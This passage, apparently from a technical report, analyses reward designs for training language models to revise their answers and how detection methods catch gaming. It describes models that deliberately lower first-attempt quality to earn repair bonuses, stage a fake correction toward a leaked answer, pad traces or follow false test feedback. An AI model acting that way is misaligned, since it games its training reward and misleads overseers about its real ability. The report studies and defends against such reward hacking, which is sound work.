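At γ = 1, the intermediate rewards cancel, leaving only the final reward. At the paper's setting of γ = 0.5, with two attempts, the formula reduces to r2 − 0.5·r1, so a wrong first attempt still earns a higher total for the same second attempt.

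Cho and colleagues compared four values of γ in training. The rewards and margins below follow from the formula, and the last column gives the researchers' description of the training runs.

| γ | Reward for two attempts | First-attempt margin | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r2 − r1 | −1 | The difference grew, often because r1 fell |
| 0.5 | r2 − 0.5·r1 | −0.5 | They chose this setting |
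| 1 | r2 | 0 | The two answers became tightly coupled, and the model did not learn to correct itself |
| 2 | r1 + r2 | +1 | Training was unstable |

In the run with γ = 0, the first reward falls, which is an observed case of the exploit that Cho and colleagues warn about. They write that training lowered it "deliberately", but they show only learning curves and did not test for intent. Setting γ to 1 removes the incentive to err, but behaviour collapse returns.

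At γ = 0.5, first attempts improved in spite of the negative margin. These are the percentages of 500 Python problems from the MBPP benchmark that the models solved:

| Model | Original model, shown three examples | First attempt before CoCoS | First attempt after CoCoS | Revision after CoCoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.8 | 9.0 | 45.0 | 54.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.6 | 10.4 | 57.2 | 59.4 |
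| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 46.4 | 16.6 | 48.2 | 60.4 |

The scores before CoCoS are low because Cho and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on other data to make their code readable by the tests, then tested them without examples in the prompt. For Qwen and DeepSeek-Coder, most of the rise only returns them to what the original models could do with examples. Llama improved well beyond that. On two other benchmarks, HumanEval and ODEX, first attempts improved in five of six cases. The exception was DeepSeek-Coder on ODEX, which fell from 27.3% to 26.2%.

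These results don't rule out an effect of the incentive, since first attempts might have improved more without it. Testing this would require a matching run that trains only the first attempt, and the paper doesn't include one. The closest comparison, Turn-RL, trains only the revision, using first answers sampled beforehand. Its first attempts were slightly better than CoCoS's on Qwen, at 46.4%, but much worse on Llama, at 16.6%, and DeepSeek-Coder, at 36.4%.

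The exploit most likely didn't appear because the models were still poor at repair. At γ = 0.5, the average reward after a correct first answer is the probability that the model keeps it correct minus 0.5, and the average reward after a wrong first answer is the probability that the model repairs it. The table shows estimates of both averages from the MBPP results after training, where a program counts as correct only if it passes every test.

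| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers repaired | Right start earns | Wrong start earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 96% | 20% | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98% | 8% | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 98% | 25% | 0.48 | 0.25 |

A correct first attempt still earned more reward than a wrong one for all three models. With γ = 0 and the same rates, a correct first attempt would earn slightly less than zero, so a wrong one would earn more even if the model rarely repaired it. This is consistent with the runs, in which first attempts got worse at γ = 0 and improved at γ = 0.5. As with SCoRe's figures, these are average repair rates, and the rate for manufactured errors is probably higher.

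Failing only a few tests doesn't make the exploit worthwhile at a lower chance of a successful fix. Suppose the first program passes a fraction f of the tests, and the revision either fixes everything, with probability q, or leaves the program as it was. The average reward is then q + f(0.5 − q), which rises with f as long as q is below one half.

Cho and colleagues also trained Qwen with an all-or-nothing reward instead of partial credit for the fraction of tests passed. First-attempt accuracy on MBPP was 45.0% with either reward. On HumanEval, it was 24.4% with the all-or-nothing reward and 29.3% with partial credit. If partial credit had taught the model to fail a few tests on purpose, its first attempts should have been worse than with the all-or-nothing reward.

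The models' tendency to repeat their first program may also have protected the quality of first attempts. When the original Qwen model's second program was wrong, it was almost identical to the first in 93% of cases. A policy that repeats its program earns 0.5·r1 under CoCoS, so it can earn more only by writing a better first program. With γ = 0, repeating a program earns nothing, however good the program is.

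One of the paper's examples of successful correction shows how easy a manufactured error could be to repair. The tests call a function named "test_duplicate". The first program has the right logic but names the function "contains_duplicate", so every test fails, and the revision changes little more than the name. This trace receives a reward of 1, while a first attempt with the right name would have received 0.5. There is no evidence that training caused this mistake. Counting misnamed functions at several points in training would show whether they were becoming more common.

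Cho and colleagues trained with only two attempts and suggest using more in future work. With the same γ, more attempts would strengthen the incentive to start with a wrong answer. For three attempts, the formula becomes r3 − 0.5·r2 − 0.25·r1. An answer that is right throughout earns 0.25, and one that is wrong until the last attempt earns 1. With four attempts, being right throughout earns only 0.125.

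### Progress rewards from learned estimators

Rewarding individual reasoning steps requires estimating the chance of success before there is an answer to check. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur and colleagues (2024) reward each step according to how much it changes the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. They measure that chance under a separate policy, called the prover, and train another model to predict the change. The measure is negative when a step lowers the chance.

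The effect of estimation errors depends on how the trainer uses the estimates. If it credits the full sum of gains and losses to the whole trace, errors in the intermediate estimates cancel, because the potential can be any function of the text. Only the first and last estimates remain, and the first is the same for every trace on the problem. If the last estimate replaces the answer check, the model can earn reward by raising that estimate without improving its answer. For example, an empty self-check that raised it from 0.90 to 0.97 would earn 0.07. Ending the sum with the result of the real answer check removes this reward.

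If the trainer credits each step with only its own change, the estimates don't cancel out, so each one affects training. In the worked example, the error gets −0.5 and the repair gets +0.8, so training discourages the error and encourages the repair. If the estimator missed the error and stayed at 0.6, the error would get 0, still less than the 0.3 for a right step. The error would get more credit than the right step only if the estimator rated it higher.

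Treating gains and losses differently does more damage. If a developer caps losses at 0.2 to keep training stable but leaves gains uncapped, the trace with the manufactured error earns −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, twice as much as the honest one. OPERA goes further, since its reflection reward counts only the steps that raise the estimate.

Counting only gains also turns random error in the estimates into a reward for padding. Suppose each estimate is randomly too high or too low by 0.02, and the model adds steps that change nothing. A quarter of those steps will appear to gain 0.04, so each step earns 0.01 on average, and a hundred such steps would earn as much as a right answer. If losses counted too, the random errors would cancel except for those in the first and last estimates.

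Estimates can also go out of date. A value of 0.1 after an error is accurate for a policy that repairs one such error in ten. If the policy learns to repair nine in ten, the true chance of success after the error is 0.9, so the repair adds little. An estimator trained earlier, or based on a weaker prover, may still give 0.1. If the reward counts only gains, the manufactured error then still earns 0.8, whereas an up-to-date estimate would reduce this to 0.3, which is what the honest trace earns.

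A gains-only reward can favor errors even when the estimated chances of success are accurate. On an easy problem with a 90% chance of success, a correct first step can earn at most 0.1. An error that lowers the chance to 50% isn't penalized, and recovering from it earns 0.5. Since recovery happens half the time, the error earns 0.25 on average. Unless the reward for the final answer outweighs this difference, the policy earns more by making the error.

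An estimator can also give too little credit for a repair. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the weakest process reward model accepted only 27% of correct solutions that contained a corrected mistake. If such an estimator raised its estimate only from 0.1 to 0.2 after a sound repair, the full sum of gains and losses would be −0.4, against +0.3 for the trace that was correct from the start. Training would then discourage manufactured errors but also penalise the model for admitting and fixing a genuine one.

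## Do penalties for needless revision and protection of the first attempt work?

Penalties can teach a model to keep its right answers, but they do little to stop manufactured errors. It is more reliable to ensure that the reward for fixing a mistake doesn't also reinforce making it. A developer can do this by scoring each attempt separately, or by having the model correct answers that it gets no credit for writing. Each safeguard has a drawback, often that the model corrects fewer of its genuine mistakes.

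### Penalties for spoiling a right answer

Several of the rewards described so far deduct points when a revision turns a right answer into a wrong one. This penalty never applies to a manufactured error that is later repaired, because that revision goes from wrong to right. It does apply to some traces that start right, so it makes starting wrong slightly more attractive. If the policy keeps a right answer with probability q_c and the penalty is p, the expected credit for a right start falls by λp(1 − q_c), where λ is the credit share. With p = 0.5, λ = 1 and q_c = 0.9, a right start loses 0.05 on average and a wrong start loses nothing. The effect shrinks as the policy learns to keep its right answers.

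The penalty also discourages honest corrections, because the model can't be sure which of its answers are wrong. Suppose a right final answer earns 1, changing a wrong answer fixes it half the time, and changing a right answer always spoils it. Without a penalty, changing an answer raises the expected reward only when the chance that it is wrong is above 67%. A penalty of 0.5 for changing a right answer raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 1 raises it to 80%.

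The strongest evidence for this penalty comes from *Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method, CIPO, gives the model a problem and one of its own earlier attempts, then has it answer again. It deducts points if the earlier attempt was right and the new answer is wrong. Qwen3-4B averaged 64.4% on six mathematics benchmarks with the penalty and 57.4% without it. Ordinary GRPO, which includes no correction training, reached 59.8%. The benchmarks test single answers, so leaving out the penalty hurt ordinary problem solving as well as revision.

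The protection may not carry over to situations that training left out. Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B to give a second answer and penalized it for abandoning a correct first one. When they then argued against the trained model's answers, it gave up a correct answer on 15.0% of all questions, compared with 10.3% for the untrained model. Both figures varied by more than two points between runs or samples, so the increase is uncertain, but the penalty clearly gave no protection. This is probably because the training included no arguments against the model's answers.

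### A flat cost for every change

A developer could instead subtract a fixed penalty c from the reward each time the model changes its answer, whether or not the change helps. The thresholds below were calculated for this report and apply to SCoRe's bonus, which adds α to the reward for a successful repair.

The cost reduces what a repaired error earns, so the first-attempt margin rises from 1 − λα to 1 − λα + λc. It is positive, and manufactured errors no longer pay, when

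c > α − 1/λ

Now consider an honest mistake that the policy can repair with probability q. Attempting the repair earns q(1 + α) − c on average, and leaving the answer alone earns 0. The policy therefore does better by not trying when

c > q(1 + α)

With α = 10 and λ = 1, the cost must exceed 9 to deter manufactured errors but stay below 11q to preserve honest repair. No cost does both when q is below 9/11, or about 0.82. Smaller bonuses leave more room:

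| Bonus α (with λ = 1) | Cost needed to deter manufactured errors | Honest repair still pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 |
| 2 | more than 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 | more than 4 | 0.67 |
| 10 | more than 9 | 0.82 |

The model trained with SCoRe corrected 14.5% of its wrong first answers on MATH. At that rate, an attempted correction earns an average reward of about 1.6, so a penalty of 9 would end revision.

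The calculation assumes that the policy always repairs its manufactured errors, which is reasonable for problems it could have solved immediately. If those repairs sometimes fail too, a smaller penalty is enough to deter the manufactured errors. With α = 10 and λ = 1, a single penalty can deter them and still leave honest repairs worthwhile, as long as honest repairs succeed no more than about 18 percentage points less often than repairs of manufactured errors.

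A smaller bonus would work better than a flat penalty. Cutting α from 10 to 1 reduces the reward for a repaired error by 9 points, just as a penalty of 9 does, so the margin is the same. But an honest attempt at a repair then earns 2q on average, which is always more than leaving the wrong answer in place earns. A flat penalty has the advantage of also applying to changes that fail. Neither measure affects empty checks or padding, which leave the answer unchanged.

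### Equal penalties for giving in and for refusing to listen

In Abbasloo and Cheng's Self-Disagreement method, the model challenges its own answer. It loses 0.5 if it abandons a correct answer, and the same amount if it rejects a correct challenge to a wrong one. Abbasloo and Cheng argue that penalising only the first fault would make the model stable by making it unwilling to revise.

The rest of the reward preserves this symmetry. The model also earns 0.4 for correctly judging whether the challenge is right. If its first answer is right and the challenge is wrong, it earns 2.4 by rejecting the challenge and 0.5 by accepting it. If its first answer is wrong and the challenge is right, it earns 1.4 by accepting the challenge and loses 0.5 by rejecting it. In both cases, the right decision is worth 1.9 more than the wrong one.

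The results were much less symmetrical. Abbasloo and Cheng tested the models on 327 questions, with challenges from 17 sources, most of them other language models. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions in each situation, and the last column is the simple average of the two.

| Model | Held a right answer | Yielded to a right challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.3 | 84.1 | 68.7 |
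| Qwen3-8B, trained | 88.9 | 53.3 | 71.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 25.1 | 93.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2 9B, trained | 89.5 | 55.4 | 72.5 |

The untrained models changed their answers after almost any challenge. After training, they kept right answers far more often but rejected nearly half of the valid corrections. Qwen's average across the two situations rose by only 2.4 points, but its final answers improved by 12.3 points over the whole test. This implies that its first answer was right more often than it was wrong and validly challenged.

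Equal penalties don't produce equal error rates if one mistake is much more common than the other. At the start of training, the model probably gave up correct answers more often than it failed to fix wrong ones. Reducing the first mistake therefore raised the reward more, even though the model also made fewer valid corrections.

Some of the change is better judgment, not just more reluctance to switch answers. Abbasloo and Cheng multiply the odds of holding when the model is right by the odds of yielding when the challenger is right. A model that decided without regard to who was right would score 1. Training raised the score from 6.0 to 9.1 on Qwen and from 4.6 to 10.6 on Gemma. Abbasloo and Cheng also biased the untrained Gemma towards keeping its first answer until it switched as rarely as the trained model. Its final answers were still 7.5 and 4.4 points less accurate than the trained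 model's against two outside challengers.

The two penalties may account for little of the improvement. When the model had to judge the challenge but got no reward for judging correctly, it gave up a right answer on 2.9% of all questions, compared with 1.0% under the full reward and 10.3% before training. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on rewarding that judgment. Rewarding the final answer after a challenge seems to matter most, but these comparisons don't separate its effect from that of the penalties.

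Neither penalty applies when the model makes a mistake and then repairs it. Self-Disagreement's protection against manufactured errors comes from the rest of its reward, which, when the final answer is right, is at least as high for a right first answer as for a wrong one.

### Anchoring the first attempt

Anchoring uses a KL penalty to keep the first attempt close to the starting model, as SCoRe's Stage I does. This targets manufactured errors directly, because a policy that closely imitates the starting model can't make many more mistakes than that model. But a penalty strong enough to counteract a large bonus would leave the first attempt almost no room to improve.

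Suppose the starting model gets a problem wrong on 5% of its first attempts, and the developer wants to keep that rate below 10%. If the reward is 9 higher after a wrong first attempt than after a right one, the earlier formula for the optimum of training requires a penalty weight β of at least 12, far above SCoRe's maximum of 0.25. At a weight of 12, a reward of 1 for a right first answer would raise the success rate on a different problem only from 50% to 52%.

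Small models can fail even when the penalty for changing the first attempt is much weaker. Cho and colleagues traced the collapse of Qwen2.5-1.5B to its tendency to write nearly the same program twice. It did this in 93% of the cases where its second program was wrong, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model used for SCoRe. The reward favours a changed second program, but the same weights produce both programs, so learning to change the second also changed the first. The penalty for changing the first then grew until it overwhelmed training.

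To test this explanation, Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to give two different answers, using examples that paired its own first attempts with second attempts from Gemini. The fine-tuned model did not collapse, even with an anchoring weight of 0.25, and the original model did not collapse without the anchor. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. Fine-tuning also taught the model to correct programs from the benchmark used in the experiment, so greater skill at repair may have kept training stable.

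### Crediting each attempt separately

Separate credit sets the credit share λ to zero, so the first-attempt margin stays positive however large the correction bonus is. Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) adapted GRPO to assign credit separately in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*. They divide a trace into blocks, score each block, and apply its advantage only to that block's tokens.

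Choosing a baseline for later blocks is difficult. All first attempts in a group start from the same problem, so their average reward is a fair baseline. Revisions start from different first attempts, some right and some wrong, so Pavlenko and colleagues compare each revision only with others in the group whose first attempts had the same outcome.

The table shows their method applied to SCoRe's bonus in a group of eight traces. As in their experiments, the advantages are differences from the baseline and are not divided by the standard deviation.

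| Trace | First attempt | Revision, compared with the whole group | Revision, compared within the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| right→right (six traces) | +0.25 | −1.13 | 0 |
| wrong→right (one trace) | −0.75 | +8.88 | +5.50 |
| wrong→wrong (one trace) | −0.75 | −2.13 | −5.50 |

The first attempts are safe with either baseline, since a wrong start always gets −0.75. The choice matters for the revisions, because comparing them with the whole group gives six successful confirmations a negative advantage for earning less than a repair. Over many groups, occasional spoiled answers with far lower scores would counteract this, but individual updates would be noisy. Comparing revisions only with others that had the same outcome removes the problem.

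That comparison works poorly when few first attempts are wrong. If only one trace in the group starts wrong, its revision is compared only with itself, so its advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the repair, however large the bonus. Pavlenko and colleagues acknowledge that rare outcomes make the baseline unreliable. They used groups of 32 traces, which makes single-member comparisons less common.

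Their clearest evidence that shared credit does harm comes from a different task. They trained models to solve a mathematics problem and then state their confidence in the answer. In one version, a single score combined 1 for a right answer with a logarithmic penalty for misplaced confidence. The model often learned to refuse to answer and then report almost no confidence. Refusing made the reward for stating confidence accurately easy to earn, much as a manufactured error makes a repair easy.

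The formula explains why. Let p be the chance that the model solves the problem, and suppose it reports that chance exactly. Using natural logarithms, its average reward is

p + p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)

When the answer and the confidence report share one score, a model that refuses and reports a confidence of 0.001 earns almost exactly 0, so trying to solve the problem earns more only if p, the chance of solving it, is above about 65%. With separate credit, trying earns p on average and refusing earns 0, so the model always has a reason to try. Pavlenko and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with separate credit and saw no such refusals, and its accuracy on MATH500 reached 76.7%. They don't say how often the runs with a shared score collapsed.

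A better formula can also solve the problem without separate credit. If the penalty is the squared error of the reported confidence, the average reward for solving is p², which is never less than the reward for refusing. Under this penalty, Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.0% accuracy with a shared score and 75.1% with separate credit. Separate credit therefore protects against a badly chosen combination of rewards, and it did not lower accuracy in this comparison.

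Pavlenko and colleagues also tried the method on two attempts at a mathematics problem. Each right answer earned 1, and a wrong second answer earned 0.1 if it differed from the first. Second attempts by Qwen2.5-3B were consistently better than first attempts. But this reward has no correction bonus, and even if the two attempts shared a score, two right answers would earn 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 1. The test therefore can't show whether separate credit prevents manufactured errors. The reward also slightly encourages needless revision, since a new wrong answer earns more than repeating the old one.

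Crediting the attempts separately also requires a clear boundary between them. Tags can mark that boundary, but a single stretch of reasoning often has no clear one. If the boundary is in the wrong place, training would again reward part of the mistake for the correction that followed.

### Correcting mistakes that earn no credit

A trainer can avoid the boundary problem by placing the mistake in the prompt. The policy then writes only the correction, so the reward can't reinforce the mistake. CIPO and another method, Cobalt, do this but take the mistakes from different sources.

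At each training step in CIPO, the policy answers a batch of problems, and the trainer scores and reinforces these answers as in ordinary GRPO. The trainer then puts some of the answers into new prompts with the original problems, and the policy answers again. Ren and colleagues calculate advantages separately for the two sets of answers and apply the second set's advantages only to the new text. A wrong first answer therefore keeps its low score even if the policy later corrects it.

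The trainer also includes right answers in these prompts so that the model practises keeping them right. It increases the share of right answers when the model starts changing them to wrong ones, and the share of wrong answers when the model reliably keeps the right ones. Accuracy fell from 64.4% to 60.2% when the researchers instead used a fixed mix of half right and half wrong answers.

CIPO improved both first answers and corrections. On the mathematics part of CriticBench, which tests models on finding and correcting errors in existing solutions, Qwen3-4B corrected 67.6% before training, 70.7% after GRPO and 75.4% after CIPO. The benchmark supplies the faulty solutions, so these scores don't directly measure how well the model repairs its own.

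The SCoRe experiments show why that difference matters. As Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a model on corrections collected beforehand, it became better at repairing a fixed set of first answers but worse at repairing its own new ones, because the training examples no longer matched its mistakes. CIPO avoids this mismatch by collecting new attempts throughout training. When Ren and colleagues instead reused attempts from the start of training, average accuracy was about 60.5%, only slightly better than ordinary GRPO.

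During training with Cobalt, the policy can't manufacture errors in the earlier attempts because a reference model wrote them. In *Bridging Online and Offline RL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had this model write up to three programs for each coding problem, with test results after each one. They kept only exchanges that contained at least one correct program, then cut them into partial exchanges. The policy continues each with a single new program and earns reward only for that program.

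The reward includes a small bonus for improvement, worth 0.1 times the gain over the best earlier program. The earlier programs are fixed before the policy starts writing, so the policy can't increase this bonus by making them worse. The total reward is capped at 1, which a properly formatted program reaches by passing every test, so the bonus affects only programs that still fail some tests. The cap also limits another small bonus for long reasoning and certain keywords, which could otherwise reward padding on correct programs.

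In preliminary runs, Chen and colleagues found that models rewarded for the exact fraction of tests passed learned to game the reward by continuing to write partly correct programs. They switched to fixed rewards of 1 for passing every test, 0.2 for at least half, 0 for fewer and −0.1 for none.

The Cobalt paper also proves a limit on how much reward the policy loses by practising on another model's programs. If the policy stays within a KL divergence η of the reference model in every situation, its average reward over T turns is at most 2√2·(T + 1)·√η below the best it could have achieved under the same restriction. With T = 3 and η = 0.01, the limit is about 1.1, which guarantees nothing because rewards in the proof lie between 0 and 1. The case for Cobalt therefore rests on its experimental results.

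Those results suggest that skill at fixing another model's mistakes can transfer. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench programming problems that versions of Qwen3-8B solved. GRPO and VeRPO, a variant of GRPO with denser rewards, trained the model on whole exchanges it generated itself.

| Training | First program | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on whole exchanges | 28.4 | 30.5 |
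| VeRPO on whole exchanges | 29.1 | 33.1 |
| Cobalt | 26.8 | 34.9 |
| Training on single programs, then Cobalt | 28.0 | 34.6 |

Cobalt's weaker first programs and larger improvements are more likely due to less practice at first attempts than to manufactured errors. Manufactured errors would produce the same pattern, but Cobalt's training did not reward them, and training on single programs beforehand closed much of the gap. The transfer may also have worked better than in the SCoRe experiments because the reference model was a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B and the policy sampled its own corrections instead of imitating recorded ones.

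The drawback appeared when the test results were false. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two tests, so that no correct program could pass either. They counted edits that made a program pass a false test it had failed, while it still passed the true tests shown to the model. The count rose from 229 for the original Qwen3-8B to 855 after training on single programs and then Cobalt. The model had been trained to correct programs only with true feedback, and it apparently learned to follow feedback without checking whether it was true.

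Adding examples with false test results to the training data reduced the count to 85. Over eight rounds of partly false feedback, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 50.5% with those examples and fell from 47.0% to 41.4% without them. The remedy worked less well on another model of the same size, distilled from DeepSeek's R1, where such edits rose from 61 to 196 and the added examples brought them down only to 119. Training on supplied mistakes therefore needs to include cases where the right response is to leave the work alone, just as CIPO needs right answers in its prompts.

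### Paying for reflection only when the answer is right

If a developer still wants to reward reflection, one safeguard is to give the reward only when the final answer is right. This stops a model from collecting reflection rewards instead of solving the problem. The best-documented example comes from a search agent whose reward had the same weakness, although it wasn't for reflection.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The reward was the answer's F1 overlap with the reference answer, plus a bonus for basing the answer on retrieved text, minus penalties for excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed commands. The model could earn the bonus and avoid the penalties without answering correctly.

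After about 1,000 training steps, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but the share of exact answers on separate test questions had fallen from about 26.8% to 19.9%. About 88% of the answers were still rated as grounded in the retrieved text. Training collapsed around step 1,302, as responses grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again around step 1,416, which suggests that length was not the underlying cause.

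The fix multiplies the extra terms by a gate that depends on the F1 score:

R = F1 + F1·σ(F1)·(extra terms), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

An answer with no overlap gets nothing from the extra terms, one with an F1 score of 0.5 gets 31% of their value, and a perfect answer gets 73%. The practical advantage of a smooth gate is that a partly right answer still gets some reward for good behaviour. Verma argues for it partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO doesn't need that because it never differentiates the reward.

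The size of the benefit is unclear. Verma compared runs with and without the gate and says the ungated run performed worse, but gives no figures. That run did not repeat the earlier collapse, perhaps because the later runs used an additional method to stabilise training. The final model's accuracy is also uncertain, since two evaluations with 500 questions per dataset put its average at 30.8% and 23.1%.

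The gate can also cancel useful penalties. Verma's formula applies it to penalties as well as rewards, so when an answer is completely wrong, the model isn't penalized for extra searches. If a developer put a penalty for padding inside the same gate, the model could pad failed traces without losing any reward. Keeping such penalties outside the gate would avoid this.

On very hard problems, almost every answer may be wrong, so the gate would rarely open and the extra terms would have little or no effect on training. The reward for reflection would then largely disappear on the problems where the model most needs to correct itself. Verma recommends starting such tasks with supervised examples, partial credit or easier problems.

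A gate that rewards reflection only when the final answer is right changes little for traces that end with a right answer. Empty checks and padding are still rewarded if the answer was already right, and so is a manufactured error once the model corrects it. Suppose a right final answer scores 1, and each corrected mistake adds 0.25 if the final answer is right. A trace that first gives 17 × 6 as 92 and then corrects it to 102 scores 1.25, while one that gives 102 immediately scores 1. If the whole trace shares one score, the margin of the immediate answer over the manufactured error is −0.25, the same as without the gate.

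## Can a verifier tell a manufactured error from an honest one?

A verifier that reads a single trace usually can't tell a manufactured error from an honest one, because the two can consist of the same words. A developer can instead estimate whether the model errs more often than it would have without the bonus, by comparing it with a model trained without one. The developer can also avoid having to distinguish the two by penalizing every wrong step, whatever its cause.

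The invented trace gives 17 × 6 as 92 and then corrects it to 102. Suppose a model trained without a correction bonus initially gets such products wrong on 5% of its attempts, and a model trained with the bonus does so on 20%. The bonus then accounts for three quarters of the second model's errors, but nothing in the text shows which ones. Even a perfect reader would need both error rates to work out that each error has a 75% chance of being manufactured, and could not be more certain than that about any one of them.

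### Comparing first attempts with a matched run

The most direct test is to train the same model twice on the same data, with and without the bonus, and compare first-attempt accuracy at the same training step. This comparison revealed the damage in the chart-to-code experiment. It requires at least one extra training run, and preferably several runs both with and without the bonus, because accuracy also varies with the random seed.

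Comparing two models' average accuracy can miss a small effect. Abbasloo and Cheng used this comparison as a control, on a test of 327 questions. If each model answers about 70% of them correctly, with one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 percentage points, so manufactured errors on 5% of questions could easily go unnoticed.

Manufactured errors are easier to spot on problems that a comparison model, trained without the bonus, nearly always solves, because honest errors are rare there. The developer should choose these problems with one batch of the comparison model's answers and measure accuracy on another. If one batch serves both purposes, the selection favors problems that the comparison model solved by luck, which makes its accuracy look too high.

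A gap can also appear when the policy gains nothing from errors. A large bonus may let revisions dominate the updates, which slows improvement in first attempts.

### Resampling from just before the error

A developer can also test a particular point in a trace. The method is to cut the trace just before the wrong step, let the trained model continue many times, and count how often it makes an error there. An earlier version of the model then continues from the same text. Suppose the results are:

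| Model | Continuations | Wrong next step |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 100 | 8 |
| Trained model | 100 | 30 |

The difference is 22 points. Its standard error is

√(0.08 × 0.92/100 + 0.30 × 0.70/100) ≈ 0.053

This gives a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 32 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller differences need far more samples. For example, reliably detecting a rise from 5% to 8% takes about 1,050 continuations from each model.

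Resampling on this scale has precedents. *Thought Anchors* (2025) collected 100 continuations from each sentence of 20 solutions to see how the chance of a right answer changed from sentence to sentence. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) used eight continuations per starting point and reported Wilson intervals, which suit small samples. Eight are too few for this test because the intervals would be too wide. Two errors in eight give an interval of 7% to 59%, and one error gives 2% to 47%.

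The choice of points to resample can make two models' error rates look different when they are equal overall. Suppose the trained model errs 20% of the time on algebra and never on geometry, while the earlier model does the reverse. With equal numbers of algebra and geometry problems, the two models have the same overall error rate. But all the trained model's errors are in algebra, so resampling from those errors would show a 20% error rate for the trained model and zero for the earlier one. Choosing points without regard to errors, for example by taking every multiplication in a random set of traces, avoids this bias.

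A matched training run without the bonus is a better comparison than the starting model. If the starting model errs 30% of the time and ordinary training would have reduced this to 5%, a model trained with the bonus that errs 25% of the time looks improved, even though most of its errors are manufactured. Either comparison model may also make extra mistakes when it continues from the bonus-trained model's text, because the style of reasoning differs from its own.

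### Removing the chance to revise

If the model makes errors because it expects a chance to revise, telling it that its first answer is final should reduce them. This test needs only a second prompt. But an honest model may also work more carefully when it has one chance, so the comparison model should receive both prompts too. Suppose the notice lowers the trained model's error rate from 20% to 8% and the comparison model's from 7% to 6%. The trained model's rate falls by 12 points and the comparison model's by 1, so the 11-point difference is the suspicious part.

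An unchanged error rate wouldn't show that the model's errors are honest, because reinforcement learning may have given it a general habit of starting badly, whatever the prompt says about revision. In a single reasoning trace, the model may also ignore the notice and revise anyway, so the developer has to score the first answer it writes.

### Looking for an answer the model already had

A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activations. It may show whether the model could have been right. If a probe can recover the correct answer, 102, from the activations just before the model writes 92, then the correct answer was available in some form.

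Recovering the right answer with a probe doesn't show that the model was able to use it. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can write out a correct verification and still answer wrongly. A powerful probe may also work out the answer itself from the numbers in the problem. It would be evidence of manufactured errors if the right answer were recoverable for a higher share of errors in the model trained with the bonus than in the matched model. The test requires access to the model's weights and enough labelled examples to train and check the probe.

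*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a simpler method that needs no access to activations. It cuts a reasoning trace at several points, forces the model to answer immediately, and measures how much reward those early answers earn. A high score means the model could have earned the reward with little of its written reasoning.

The method was designed to catch models that use answers leaked in the prompt, but one example looks much like a staged correction. Asked to count a certain kind of triangle in a cube, a model first wrote a wrong intermediate result, then switched to the leaked answer as if correcting itself. When forced to answer early, it already gave the leaked answer. The training hadn't rewarded correction, so this wasn't a manufactured error, but the model didn't find its answer through the apparent correction.

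In one set of mathematics tests with leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 score close to 1.0, while a language model that read the reasoning stayed near 0.7. TRACE may not perform as well on manufactured errors. A model that can do 17 × 6 without written reasoning will answer correctly when its reasoning is cut short, whether its later error is honest or manufactured. Padding also raises TRACE's own score, because the model keeps writing after it has the answer. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring this effect by comparing the trained model with the initial one on problems without loopholes.

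### Are the errors becoming easier to repair?

Because only repaired errors earn the bonus, training is likely to favour mistakes that are easy to fix, such as a misnamed function. An unusually high repair rate is therefore a warning sign that errors are being manufactured.

*A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often models ordinarily recover from wrong answers. When they continued reasoning from a point where their current answer was wrong, a Qwen3 model recovered 26.6% of the time and a DeepSeek model 18.9%. With four continuations from each point, at least one recovered in 35.7% and 26.0% of cases, respectively.

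If all of the Qwen3 model's wrong answers had been equally easy to repair, at least one of four continuations would have repaired the error in about 71% of cases. The actual figure was much lower, which implies that the errors fall into two groups. Most were hardly ever repaired, while the rest were repaired in about three continuations out of four. Manufactured errors should enlarge the easily repaired group, so the size of that group is a better indicator of them than the average repair rate.

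The repair rate can rise for two reasons other than manufactured errors. Training may have made the model better at revision, as the bonus intended. To check, a developer can give errors from before and after training to the same unchanged model and see which it repairs more often. Alternatively, the model may have stopped making deep mistakes, leaving only small slips. The number of easily repaired errors per hundred problems should then stay the same or fall, whereas it should rise if manufactured errors are spreading.

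The success of a revision also depends on the quality of the first attempt. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) studied a model that revises its work after seeing it rendered. Revision improved 76% of the weakest first attempts but only 23% of the strongest. Poor first attempts can therefore make revision look more successful, whether their errors are manufactured or honest. True corrections are also much rarer late in a trace, according to Jiang and colleagues.

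### Keeping the cost of a repaired error

A training reward can discourage manufactured errors without determining why each error happened. If the verifier still marks a wrong step as wrong after the model repairs it, and the reward subtracts a penalty for that step, honest and manufactured errors are penalized equally. The penalty must be at least as large as the repair bonus to remove the incentive to manufacture errors.

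The labelling rules that Yang and colleagues used do keep the mark, but a developer can lose it again when combining the step scores. Suppose a verifier gives a wrong step 0.1 and every right step, including a repair, 0.9:

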